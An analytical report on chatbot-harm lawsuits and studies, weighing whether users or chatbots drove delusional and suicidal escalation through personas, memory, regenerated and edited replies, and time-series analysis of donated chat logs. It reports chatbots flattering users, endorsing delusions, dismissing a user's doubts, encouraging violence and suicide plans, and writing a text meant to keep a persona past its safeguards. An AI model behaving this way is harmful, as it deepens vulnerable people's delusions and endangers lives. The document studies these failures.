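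MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy agreed to coordinate twelve California cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. Not all of the cases are about wrongful death. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists a Brooks case alongside Shamblin's, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes claims about reinforced delusions as well as suicide. By December 1, 33 suits had been coordinated, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED reported the same day that the families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

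Nine states have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight others on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge in the October suits is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. Courts may therefore decide those suits without settling whether the user or the chatbot drove any particular conversation, because the suits depend largely on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew.

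### How suicidal conversations differ from delusional ones

Brooks's delusion grew out of a question about pi, but a suicidal user often has the intent before the conversation starts. WKBW reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users, or more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Many of them were presumably suicidal already. The user will therefore often be the one who introduced the idea, and the dispute is then about whether the chatbot deepened the intent, cut the user off from other people, or failed to intervene.

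Deepening is harder to recognize than agreement with a delusion. A chatbot can check a formula and say it is wrong, but despair is not a factual error, and a good counselor would also tell a suicidal person that their pain is real. When Adam described his hesitation in March, ChatGPT told him the hesitating part of him was "worth listening to," which a counselor might well have said. The damaging replies extend this sympathy to the plan itself, and the Raines quote several in which ChatGPT treated Adam's plans as meaningful or well thought out. A coder who labeled both kinds of reply as validation would miss the difference.

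It is difficult to prove that a chatbot isolated someone, because many suicidal people hide their intentions anyway. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died in February 2025, told a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry about her intentions but hid them from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told WKBW that the family can't know whether Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person without the chatbot. A chatbot can replace human help just by being easier to talk to, even if none of its messages look wrong. The evidence of isolation is much stronger in Adam's chats, where he proposed to let his family find out and ChatGPT argued against it.

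A chatbot can fail to interrupt a harmful conversation without having any influence over the user. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes an August 2025 blog post in which OpenAI conceded that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. OpenAI gave the example of a model that correctly points to a hotline at first but breaks its own rules many messages later. This weakens the defense that ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, since a warning does little if the conversation then carries on as before. But breaking off the conversation might not have saved him. He had told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his attempts, and a refusal might have sent him to his family or left him with no one to talk to.

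Some cases involve both delusions and suicidal behavior. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and then encouraged a suicide attempt. Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI has failed to halt one lawsuit, which alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. In such a case, the chatbot could have challenged the user's false belief before there was any intent to harm, so an investigator needs to read its replies from well before the user first mentioned violence or death.

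## Personas, custom instructions and regenerated replies

Users can shape a chatbot's replies in ways that a transcript barely shows. They can give it a character to play or standing instructions, let it store facts about them, ask for a different reply, or rewrite a reply themselves. ChatGPT's exported logs also contain material hidden from the user, usually instructions and other context. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* leaves this material out of its analysis but notes that it can influence the visible reply.

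The user, the model and the company all influence how personas, custom instructions and regenerated replies shape a conversation. The fact that a user set up the chatbot therefore does not by itself show that the user drove what followed.

| Control | User's part | Model's part | Company's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written character | A name and description, sometimes copied from a stranger | The character's actual replies | The model underneath and the limits on what characters may do |
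| Custom instructions | The standing text | How it applies that text to each new conversation | Which instructions win when the user's conflict with its own |
| Saved memory | Facts mentioned in earlier chats | Often the summary of those facts | What to store and how the model should use it |
| Regenerated reply | Which reply to keep | Every reply on offer | How many attempts to allow |
| Edited reply | The new wording | The original reply and everything after the edit | Whether to offer editing, and to whom |

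### Written characters

Sophie Rottenberg confided in Harry, a ChatGPT "therapist" that came from a popular prompt shared on Reddit, Michigan Public reports. She chose the prompt but did not write it. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the prompt included an instruction not to refer her to outside professionals.

ChatGPT still advised Sophie to see a therapist, consider medication, make a safety plan and call a crisis line, presumably because OpenAI's training outweighed the prompt on this point. But it also answered her questions about drugs and dosages as though it were a qualified professional, and it wrote a note to her parents after refusing her first two requests. Her mother, Laura Reiley, accepts that Sophie was asking for the medical advice but finds it troubling that ChatGPT gave it. In The New York Times' *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her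 Life* (2025), Reiley writes that "Harry didn't kill Sophie" but that AI catered to her impulse to hide the worst. On that reading, the impulse was Sophie's and the chatbot made it easier to act on.

Users can also end up using a persona for something other than what they set it up to do. Early that fall, Sophie asked Harry to help her build a calming morning routine. Months later, she was telling it about suicidal thoughts. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log, told NPR that the chatbot was responding to Sophie's request and not necessarily to her state of mind. Setting up a therapist persona to help with habits is weak evidence that a user chose how it would respond to a crisis.

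Character.AI is an app for talking to fictional characters, some made by the company and others by users. All of them run on the same underlying model, according to Center for Humane Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), an interview with a lawyer who was suing the company. She said her side had created test characters with explicit instructions not to be sexual, and that the characters became sexual within minutes. These were a litigant's own tests, and she did not say how many characters did not. If she described the tests accurately, the sexual content came from the model, since the user had asked for the opposite.

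Characters can also change when their users have apparently done nothing. One Character.AI user told 404 Media that she used to choose between distinct versions of the same video game character, but around June 22 they suddenly got worse and began to seem interchangeable. This suggests that much of each character's personality had come from the model or its settings rather than its description.

In the logs donated by nineteen people who reported harm from chatbots, one persona was clearly the work of both the user and ChatGPT. The user, who had been engaging in sexual roleplay, asked ChatGPT for a ritual text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards. ChatGPT wrote one, and the user pasted it into many conversations, revising it over time. The chatbot then claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior" and that the user had built a "symbolic consciousness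 scaffolding."

The user asked for the text, spread it and revised it, so the chatbot didn't drive the escalation alone. But the chatbot wrote the first version and later presented the result as a discovery. A sober reply would have pointed out that the text, like many of the Reddit seeds, described the persona it was meant to produce. Instead, the chatbot gave the user a reason to think that something had awakened and credited them with awakening it.

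Personas arose in different ways for other participants. One became attached to a character while writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play that character, and developed romantic feelings after it produced love letters. Another user was convinced that they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, and in that log the chatbot asked the user to address it as an artificial general intelligence. An investigator who saw only the later messages might assume that the user had invented this persona.

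### Saved memory

Users may not know what a chatbot has stored about them, let alone how that text changes its replies. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* with 38 US college students, who used a chatbot for their ordinary queries for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each.

The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged the original poster to be in the wrong in all ten, and each conflict ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The models answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation, or with a "memory profile" of the student that a model had extracted from the conversation. Another model counted an answer as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong. This model's judgments matched the majority of three human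 raters about 82% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

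The students had asked about coursework, food and travel, without trying to configure the models. Given a summary of those chats, three of the five models became much more likely to take their side. The students' gender, their political views and how well the model inferred their personality made no significant difference. Even long stretches of unrelated text raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. These increases are hard to call mirroring, because the text contained no information about the student.

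The memory profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction may matter more than the user's history. If they are right, the company would be more responsible for the effect in a commercial product, because it would write that instruction. However, commercial memory systems may work differently from the simple one in the study, and a quarrel over travel plans is very different from a delusion. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that a model can have a memory profile without becoming more agreeable.

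In a separate test, two models gave political explanations closer to a student's own views when they had inferred those views accurately, but context alone made no significant difference. A user's messages can therefore influence which opinions the model expresses, even if they have little effect on how readily it takes the user's side in a quarrel.

### Regenerated replies

A chatbot can give different answers to the same message because the model picks each piece of text partly at random. Suppose 2% of a model's replies to a message are harmful. If a user regenerates the reply 20 times, the chance that all 20 new replies are harmless is 0.98^20, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance of at least one harmful reply.

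This assumes that the attempts are independent, so each has the same 2% chance of a harmful reply whatever the earlier ones produced. That can be badly wrong if the 2% is an average over many different messages. If one message in fifty always gets a harmful reply and the other forty-nine never do, twenty attempts at a randomly chosen message are no more likely to produce a harmful reply than one attempt.

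The reply the user keeps joins the context, and the rejected ones normally drop out of it. The model then continues from a conversation in which the chatbot appears to have given the harmful answer on the first attempt. Suppose this raises the chance of a harmful reply to the next message from 2% to 10%. The user would then need seven attempts, rather than thirty-five, for a better than even chance of another harmful reply. A user can therefore make a conversation much more harmful by selecting replies, without writing anything harmful.

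The user's persistence matters a great deal in this example, but so does how often the model gives harmful replies. If the company had trained the model to give them only 0.1% of the time, twenty attempts would have had about a 2% chance of producing one. The company also decides whether to offer another attempt. Gazetteer SF found that Character.AI users could generate a new reply with a single click after one was filtered out.

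A harmful reply in a log does not prove that the user went looking for it. Someone who sends twenty different messages, each with a 2% chance of a harmful reply, has the same 33% chance of getting at least one as someone who generates twenty replies to a single such message. People also regenerate for innocent reasons, such as an answer being too long.

ChatGPT's export can help tell these cases apart because it stores a conversation as a tree, in which each regenerated reply or edited user message starts a new branch. To get a single readable conversation, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* follows the branch marked as current or, if none is marked, the longest one. This is sensible for studying what the user and chatbot carried forward, but it discards most of the evidence about how hard the user searched for the replies they kept. An investigator would need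 to count the abandoned branches and check whether the replies the user kept were more extreme than the ones they rejected.

### Edited replies and the Setzer dispute

Editing a reply gives the user the most direct control, because the user writes the chatbot's words. It became an issue after Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI. The company said Sewell had rewritten a number of replies to make them explicit, and that "the most sexually graphic responses were not originated by the Character," as quoted in CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*.

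If that is right, Sewell wrote those replies, and their presence in the context may also have influenced later replies that he did not change.

The family's side has answered a broader version of the argument. In the interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Garcia's lawyer called user autonomy on the app a "fiction," but she was referring to users creating characters, not editing replies. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that Sewell's death was "the result of prolonged abuse by AI chatbots" (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). Neither statement shows that the company was wrong about the edits.

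The chat records could probably show whether replies were edited, because Character.AI puts an "edited" label on replies that users change, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024). In a separate case in Texas, the families' lawyers said that none of the chats they cited had been edited, but that assurance doesn't cover Sewell's chats. His case was set for trial in November 2026, but no trial has tested the claim. Fortune (2026) reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January to settle multiple lawsuits, with no admission of liability in the filings.

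Even if the company is right that Sewell edited some replies, its claim covers only part of the conversation. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025) describes an early chat in which a teacher character introduced a sexual theme after Sewell had asked only for a second chance. Unless he edited that reply too, the chatbot brought up the subject. The company's statement is also about sexually graphic replies, whereas the lawsuit is about his death.

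Sewell's wording made a large difference to how the chatbot responded when he raised suicide. When he named it directly, the character he was attached to, based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, tried to dissuade him. When he wrote instead about joining her, a fantasy he had introduced, the character urged him to come. According to Garcia's lawyer, the chatbot also sometimes returned to suicide after the conversation had moved on. If so, it helped keep the subject going.

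The best evidence for Sewell's own influence is his choice of characters. A therapist character on the same app asked him not to harm himself and suggested that he talk to family, friends or a hotline. He answered that it didn't understand and went on talking to Daenerys. But choosing an affectionate character is different from choosing what it will write about death, especially for a 14-year-old.

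In December 2024 Character.AI announced that it would stop minors from editing replies. *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* says users could edit replies to add content that the company might otherwise block. The company could have disabled editing for a 14-year-old, regardless of whether the user or the chatbot wrote the explicit replies.

### Does configuring a chatbot mean driving it?

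A company might compare its chatbot to a word processor, which nobody blames for what people type. The comparison works fairly well for an edited reply, because the user typed the words. It works less well for a regenerated reply, where the user only chose among replies the model wrote. It hardly works at all for saved memory, where the user may have mentioned a fact months ago and never asked the chatbot to use it.

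When a user has written a character or custom instructions, whether they drove the escalation depends largely on whether their text requested the harmful reply. Harry's referrals went against the prompt, and so did the sexual replies in the lawyers' tests, so the instructions can't explain them. Someone who asks for a warm and encouraging manner also hasn't asked for encouragement to stop taking their medication, although a model may apply the instruction that way.

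An investigator could test the inference by removing the user's setting and rerunning the conversation, then restoring the setting and trying a different model. If the harmful reply disappears in both tests, the setting and the original model were both necessary, and it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. The pasted persona may well be such a case, because it needed both a user who kept pasting the text and a model that would write the text and act it out.

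The inference that users drive escalation is strongest when a user writes a character to confirm a particular belief, regenerates replies until it does, and edits out any remaining doubt. That user has introduced the idea, intensified it and kept it going, but may still come to treat the replies as an independent opinion. One participant in the donated logs began by using a chatbot to generate fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character.

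## Chat logs donated by people who were harmed

News stories and court filings usually quote a few messages from a much longer record. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from nineteen people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford University, led the study. About half of the logs involved a new pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half involved the idea that the chatbot was sentient. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

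The researchers' summaries of the logs show that the false ideas began in different ways. After the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly, one user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot came up with a "Stillness Wave Theory" that it and the user developed together. In other logs, the user did more to start the false ideas. One asked the chatbot to disregard reality, and another gave it a large amount of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence.

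Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes the usual pattern as a person presenting a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea and the model affirming it, sometimes helping to build on it. That pattern doesn't fit the physics case very well, because the chatbot supplied the original mistake. It also doesn't fit the Stillness Wave Theory well, because the user asked for something astonishing but the chatbot wrote the theory.

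In the clearest case of a chatbot sustaining a belief, a user discussing AI sentience shared skeptical articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress." A chatbot that only echoed its user would have adopted the doubts. However, this chatbot may have been continuing an earlier part of the conversation, since the user also believed that it was being "tormented."

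### How the researchers labeled the messages

There were nearly 400,000 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, and had a language model apply them. One code covers users who express suicidal thoughts, and another covers chatbots that claim to be sentient. The model scored each message from 0 to 10 on how clearly it fitted a code, and a score above a set cutoff counted as a match.

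To check the labels, the researchers had people rate 560 messages, 20 for each code. The model agreed with the majority of three human raters on 77.9% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the study also reports Cohen's kappa, which removes it. Given how often the model and the humans each said yes, they would have agreed on about 48.9% of the messages by luck. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

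(0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

The exact value in the study is 0.566, which is moderate agreement. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more (0.613, on a related measure), so some of the disagreement comes from codes that require judgment.

The model's mistakes were mostly false matches. In the 280 of the 560 messages that were selected at random, the model found 49 matches and the human majority found 25. The study's percentages are therefore probably too high overall, perhaps by a factor of two, but the error varies a lot between codes. Humans confirmed 13 of the 14 messages that the model labeled as a chatbot claiming sentience, but only 4 of the 13 that it labeled as a chatbot giving the user or their ideas grand significance.

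This matters for the study's most quoted result, that chatbots showed sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. The category is broad enough to include restating what the user has said, which a good therapist also does. The model applied that label to 36.3% of chatbot messages. Grand significance, at 37.5%, is much more worrying in a conversation with someone who thinks they have overturned physics, but it's also one of the least reliable labels.

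### What users and chatbots each wrote

Some codes come in paired user and chatbot versions that can be compared. The most relevant pair is delusion endorsement, which labels a message that treats an impossible or highly implausible idea as true and is a coder's judgment rather than a diagnosis. The percentages below are averages across participants, so a person who wrote 100,000 messages counts the same as one who wrote 100.

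| What the message does | User messages | Chatbot messages |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 29.4% |
| Has metaphysical themes, such as awakening | 19.3% | 41.7% |
| Claims or implies that the chatbot is sentient | 20.6% | 21.2% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Expresses friendship or partnership | 21.6% | 10.8% |

Chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as users did. Labeling errors probably don't explain the gap, because humans confirmed similar shares of the model's matches for chatbots (9 of 12) and users (8 of 12), though these samples are tiny. But the chatbots' messages are longer, which gives them more room for a delusional sentence, as it did for the word "suicide" in Adam Raine's chats. The measure also doesn't count prompts like "go on", so a user could write that twenty times and be counted as endorsing nothing, while the chatbot may endorse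 the user's own theory in all twenty replies.

The gap is therefore decent evidence that the chatbots wrote much of the delusional text, but weak evidence about whose idea it was. Users have the higher figure for friendship, but that comparison is unreliable because the model's labels for friendly chatbot messages agreed with the human labels barely better than chance.

### What a 7.4-fold increase means

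In the study, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. These figures look like direct evidence that users influence the chatbot, so the calculation is worth examining.

The researchers took every user message with the romantic label and checked whether the chatbot expressed romantic interest in any of the next three messages. They compared how often this happened with a baseline. If a fraction p of all chatbot messages are romantic, the chance of at least one among three is

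1 − (1 − p)³

The model found 45,086 romantic chatbot messages. If chatbots wrote about half of all the messages, p is about 0.23 and the baseline chance of a romantic reply is about 54%. A 54% chance can't become 7.4 times larger, and the caption to the study's chart makes clear that 7.4 is an odds ratio. A 54% chance is odds of about 1.2 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 7.4 gives about 8.8 to 1, or a chance of about 90%. The rise from 54% to 90% is a real difference, but a much smaller one than "7.4 times more likely" suggests. The same arithmetic for sentience gives a rise from just under 60% to about 85%.

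Romantic messages cluster in romantic conversations, so neither number shows who led. Suppose a log contains 1,000 exchanges, each a user message and a reply. In 100 of them, all from one long roleplay, half of the user's messages and 80% of the replies are romantic, and neither party is influenced by what the other has just written. The other 900 exchanges are about tax and recipes. Overall, 8% of replies are romantic, but 80% are after a romantic user message, a tenfold difference even though the user's messages had no effect on the replies. Likewise, the user is ten times as likely to be romantic after a romantic reply as overall (50% against 5%).

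The donated logs have the kind of clustering that inflates these figures, although users and chatbots do react to each other and chatbots very probably do mirror affection. The researchers noticed two groups of users, one whose members discovered fantastical technologies with a chatbot they regarded as a partner, and one whose members had a romance with it. After a romantic message, users were less likely than usual to endorse a delusion in the next three messages, with odds 0.4 times the baseline. Comparing romantic moments with the whole collection therefore partly compares one kind of conversation with another. Mehta and colleagues try to measure influence more directly by fitting a time-series model to the same logs.

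### Which messages came before long conversations

If a chatbot's declarations of love kept people talking, they would help to answer the question of who kept the conversation going. For each code, the researchers fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ · (code present) + β₂ · (fraction of the conversation completed)

and used β₁ to estimate how much longer a conversation continued after a message with that code. After romantic interest from either party, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Claims of sentience and of grand significance also predicted longer conversations.

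But the equation adjusts only for a message's relative position in its conversation. A message halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left, while one halfway through a conversation of 14 (the median length in the study) has 7. Anything more common in long conversations will therefore predict more remaining messages, even if it does nothing to prolong the conversation. For example, a user who is already attached to a chatbot will probably talk for longer and hear more declarations of love.

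The paper's conclusion goes further, stating that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations, although its discussion of future work acknowledges that the results are correlations. Moore was more careful in an interview with Dupré (2026), for *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. He said chatbots seem to "encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals. The logs readily support the claim that chatbots play a role. The claim that they encourage the spirals depends more on individual cases, such as the chatbot that argued its user out of their doubts, than on the regression.

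### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every message that the model had labeled as suicidal or violent and kept 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. They then checked how the chatbot responded in the next three messages. A reply could count in more than one row.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings behind them | 66.2% | 59.6% |
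| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The first column is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots only echo their users. When users expressed a wish to die, the chatbot pushed back or pointed to outside help more than half the time. When they expressed violent thoughts, it did so about one time in six and encouraged them about one time in three. One man wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, "do it with her beside you." The intent to kill came from him, and the chatbot suggested delaying the act but also approved of it.

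A likely explanation for the contrast is that developers have worked harder on suicide than on violence, so the chatbot resists user pressure much better when the topic is suicide. If so, how far it follows a user toward harm depends heavily on training. But there is too little data to establish this. Only three participants wrote more than four of the suicidal messages and two wrote more than four of the violent ones, so the two columns may largely reflect a few people's chats.

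The researchers also hand-checked all of the users' messages but not all of the replies. In the validation sample, humans confirmed 3 of the 10 replies that the model had labeled as facilitating violence, and 3 of the 10 it had labeled as discouraging it. The labels are probably more accurate directly after a genuine threat, where fiction and metaphor are less likely to cause errors. Still, 33.3% is a rough estimate. But some chatbots clearly did encourage people who were talking about killing, as the messages themselves show.

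### How users describe their own part

Chat logs don't record why someone kept typing. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) asked nine people about this in interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. All nine said they had been through a delusional spiral. Participants often began with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, roleplay or intensive collaboration. One started with the chatbot "as a resource tool" and ended up venting to it. Some formed romantic attachments they hadn't set out to form.

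Their accounts give both parties a role. In a poster on the same interviews, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), one participant describes the chatbot as "planting seeds of grandiosity." Another remark traces the vulnerability to the user's own desires, since the chatbot "plays on the thing that you strive most," namely discovery, visibility and validation. Someone else had deliberately started a project that was "basically about bringing forth sentience." Participants also rejected the concerns of family and other people around them, so they were hearing views other than the chatbot's, though the chatbot's may have been the most flattering.

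The interviews are better evidence than the logs of what users wanted and how the replies felt to them, but worse evidence of who said what first, because people were reconstructing long conversations after changing their minds about them. "Planting seeds" could describe a chatbot that introduced an idea or one that praised an idea the user had brought. Yang and colleagues recruited from an online community of people with similar experiences, who have presumably compared stories and may have come to explain them in similar terms. In April 2026, the study had fifteen participants and was still under way.

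### Who donates a log

The same problem affects the nineteen logs. People who join a support group for those harmed by chatbots have usually concluded that a chatbot harmed them. People who blame only themselves are less likely to join, and people who still think their chatbot is conscious have no reason to. The sample therefore probably contains too many cases in which the chatbot's behavior looks bad in hindsight. It also leaves out many of the worst outcomes, since most people had to be well enough to take part.

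Like the newspaper and clinical cases, these logs leave out people who received the same flattery and came to no harm. The study therefore can't show which replies separate people who spiral from people who don't, and the researchers warn against using their codes to classify a conversation as delusional. They also had no official diagnoses and little information on participants' mental health, so they couldn't tell whether a chatbot had worsened an existing illness or set off a new one.

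Participants contributed very different amounts of material. One contributed 121,415 messages, 31% of the total, and two contributed almost half. This doesn't distort the averages in the comparison of users with chatbots, where each person counts equally, but it could easily distort the 7.4 figure, which pools everyone's messages. Five participants gave only a single conversation, so any earlier chats are missing, and the delusion may have first appeared in one of those.

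Among messages whose model the researchers could identify, 81% came from conversations with GPT-4o and 11.8% from those with GPT-5. They couldn't identify any model for nine participants. GPT-5 also produced sycophantic and delusional messages, but there were too few to compare the two models fairly. A chatbot with different training might have mirrored the same users less or contradicted them sooner. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) later reused passages from eighteen of the participants' logs in *DelusionEval* to test how other models would reply.

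## Measuring influence between user and chatbot over time

The order of messages in a log is better evidence of who led the escalation than totals and percentages are. Mehta and colleagues used that order to estimate how much each delusional message in the nineteen donated logs raised the chance of another.

Suppose a user believes they have made a great discovery. The belief could carry forward along four pathways:

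- **User to chatbot:** The user claims the discovery and the chatbot's reply endorses it. This is mirroring.
- **Chatbot to user:** The chatbot calls the discovery real and the user repeats the claim.
- **Chatbot to itself:** The chatbot has already praised the discovery and goes on praising it. This is chatbot self-influence.
- **User to themselves:** The user has claimed the discovery once and claims it again.

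### How the model works

The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of an event's odds. An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so the model can add several influences together without the probability passing 100%.

For a chatbot's reply, the equation is

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁ · z₁ + β₂ · z₂

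where α is a baseline, z₁ is the influence built up by the user's delusional messages, z₂ is the influence built up by the chatbot's own, and each β is the strength of that pathway. The equation for a user's message has the same form. Nobody can observe z, so the model calculates it from the sequence of messages:

new z = e^(−λ) · (old z + number of new delusional messages)

Each delusional message adds 1 to z, and z is then multiplied by e^(−λ) every time the recipient writes. The half-life, ln 2 / λ, is the number of messages the recipient writes before the influence halves.

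| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in messages | Effect on the recipient's next message | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 2.57 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.24 | 2.54 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |

The effect on the next message is the strength after one round of decay, because z shrinks before the recipient writes. The last column averages β · z over all messages, so it also depends on how often each party endorsed delusions.

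With no earlier delusional messages in the conversation, a typical participant's chatbot has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion in its next reply. One delusional message from the user raises that chance to about 12%, and one from the chatbot raises it to about 17%. After a long unbroken run of delusional replies from the chatbot, the chance is about 81%, even if the user has endorsed no delusions during that run. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push has stopped.

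### Do users cause sharp rises?

The user's influence on the chatbot starts out stronger than the chatbot's influence on the user but fades faster. It becomes the weaker of the two when

2.57 · e^(−1.48n) < 1.27 · e^(−0.87n)

which happens once n, the number of messages the recipient has written since, passes about 1.2. From the second message onward, the chatbot's influence on the user is therefore larger. In words, Mehta and colleagues conclude that users cause sharp rises in delusion and chatbots sustain them.

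The stronger evidence is for chatbots sustaining delusions. In about a quarter of messages, the chatbot's influence on itself added more than 2 to the log-odds of a delusional reply, multiplying the odds by at least 7.4. No other pathway reached that level in more than 3.5% of messages. High self-influence also tended to persist, with a detectable correlation across 17 messages, compared with five for the user's influence on the chatbot.

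The evidence for sharp rises is much weaker. By the recipient's next message, the user's effect on the chatbot (0.59) is barely larger than the chatbot's effect on the user (0.53). The paper describes all four pathways as significant, but the average strength of 2.57 has a 95% confidence interval from −3.16 to 8.31, which includes zero.

The interval is so wide partly because the strength of this pathway varied greatly between participants, with a standard deviation of 3.77. If strength follows a bell curve, as it does in the model, then for about a quarter of users the chatbot would become less likely to endorse a delusion just after the user did. When the pathway has average strength, even an unbroken run of delusional messages would add only about 0.76 to the chatbot's log-odds of endorsing a delusion. The spikes above 2 must therefore come mostly from a few participants whose delusional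 messages had an unusually strong effect on the chatbot.

Mehta and colleagues were surprised that users' influence on the chatbot varied more than the chatbot's influence on users, since people presumably differ more than chatbots do. They advise caution because the estimate is based on only nineteen people. Differences in personas and custom instructions might explain some of the variation, because a chatbot told to play along will follow its user more closely.

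### Does the chatbot influence the user at all?

If the chatbot only echoes the user, its replies shouldn't help predict the user's next message once the model accounts for the user's own earlier messages. To test this, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the chatbot-to-user pathway. They compared the two versions by log-likelihood, which measures how probable the messages people actually sent are under each version, with values closer to zero indicating a better fit.

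The model's log-likelihood was −130,105.75 without the pathway from chatbot to user and −128,601.92 with it. Twice the difference gives a chi-squared statistic of 3,007.66, with three degrees of freedom, one for each parameter removed (the pathway's average strength, its variation between people and its decay rate). Chance alone would produce a value above 7.8 only one time in twenty. The chatbot's replies therefore help to predict what users write, which counts against the view that the chatbot only echoes the user.

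But the statistic is so large mainly because there were so many messages. Across 180,921 user messages, the full model gave what the user actually did a probability only about 0.8% higher on average. The full model was also compared with only one alternative, and a model in which some outside factor affects both the user and the chatbot might fit as well or better.

### Prediction and cause

This is in effect a test of Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other's future beyond what the other's own past provides. A falling barometer Granger-causes storms in this sense, although it doesn't actually cause them.

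*VARX Granger Analysis* (2024) warns that unmeasured common causes can create false links, and that Granger results are not serious evidence of causation without good independent grounds for the assumed causal structure. There are some grounds here, since users read the replies and the model processes the earlier conversation. All four pathways could therefore exist, but it is harder to determine how much of the measured influence is real.

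A shared topic could produce much of the apparent influence between user and chatbot. Suppose a user discusses a physics theory with a chatbot on half of their days and ordinary work on the other half. On theory days, 60% of the user's messages and 80% of the chatbot's replies are delusional. On work days, the figures are 5% and 10%. Within each day, neither party affects the other.

When the user's previous message was not delusional, their next message is delusional 47% of the time after a delusional reply and 10% of the time after a sober one. The reply only indicates what kind of day it is, yet it appears to have a large effect even after controlling for the user's previous message. Controlling for more of the conversation would narrow the gap, but each reply could still provide further evidence of the topic.

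Mehta and colleagues' model is vulnerable to this problem because it gives each participant a single baseline for all their conversations. If one conversation is about a theory of everything and the next about a tax form, the model treats the difference as an effect of influence.

The user's unrecorded state could have a similar effect. Someone who hasn't slept for two nights may write an excited message that isn't coded as delusional. The chatbot responds to the excitement with a delusional reply, and the user, still sleepless, then writes something delusional. The chatbot's reply predicts the user's later message, but the lack of sleep may have caused that message.

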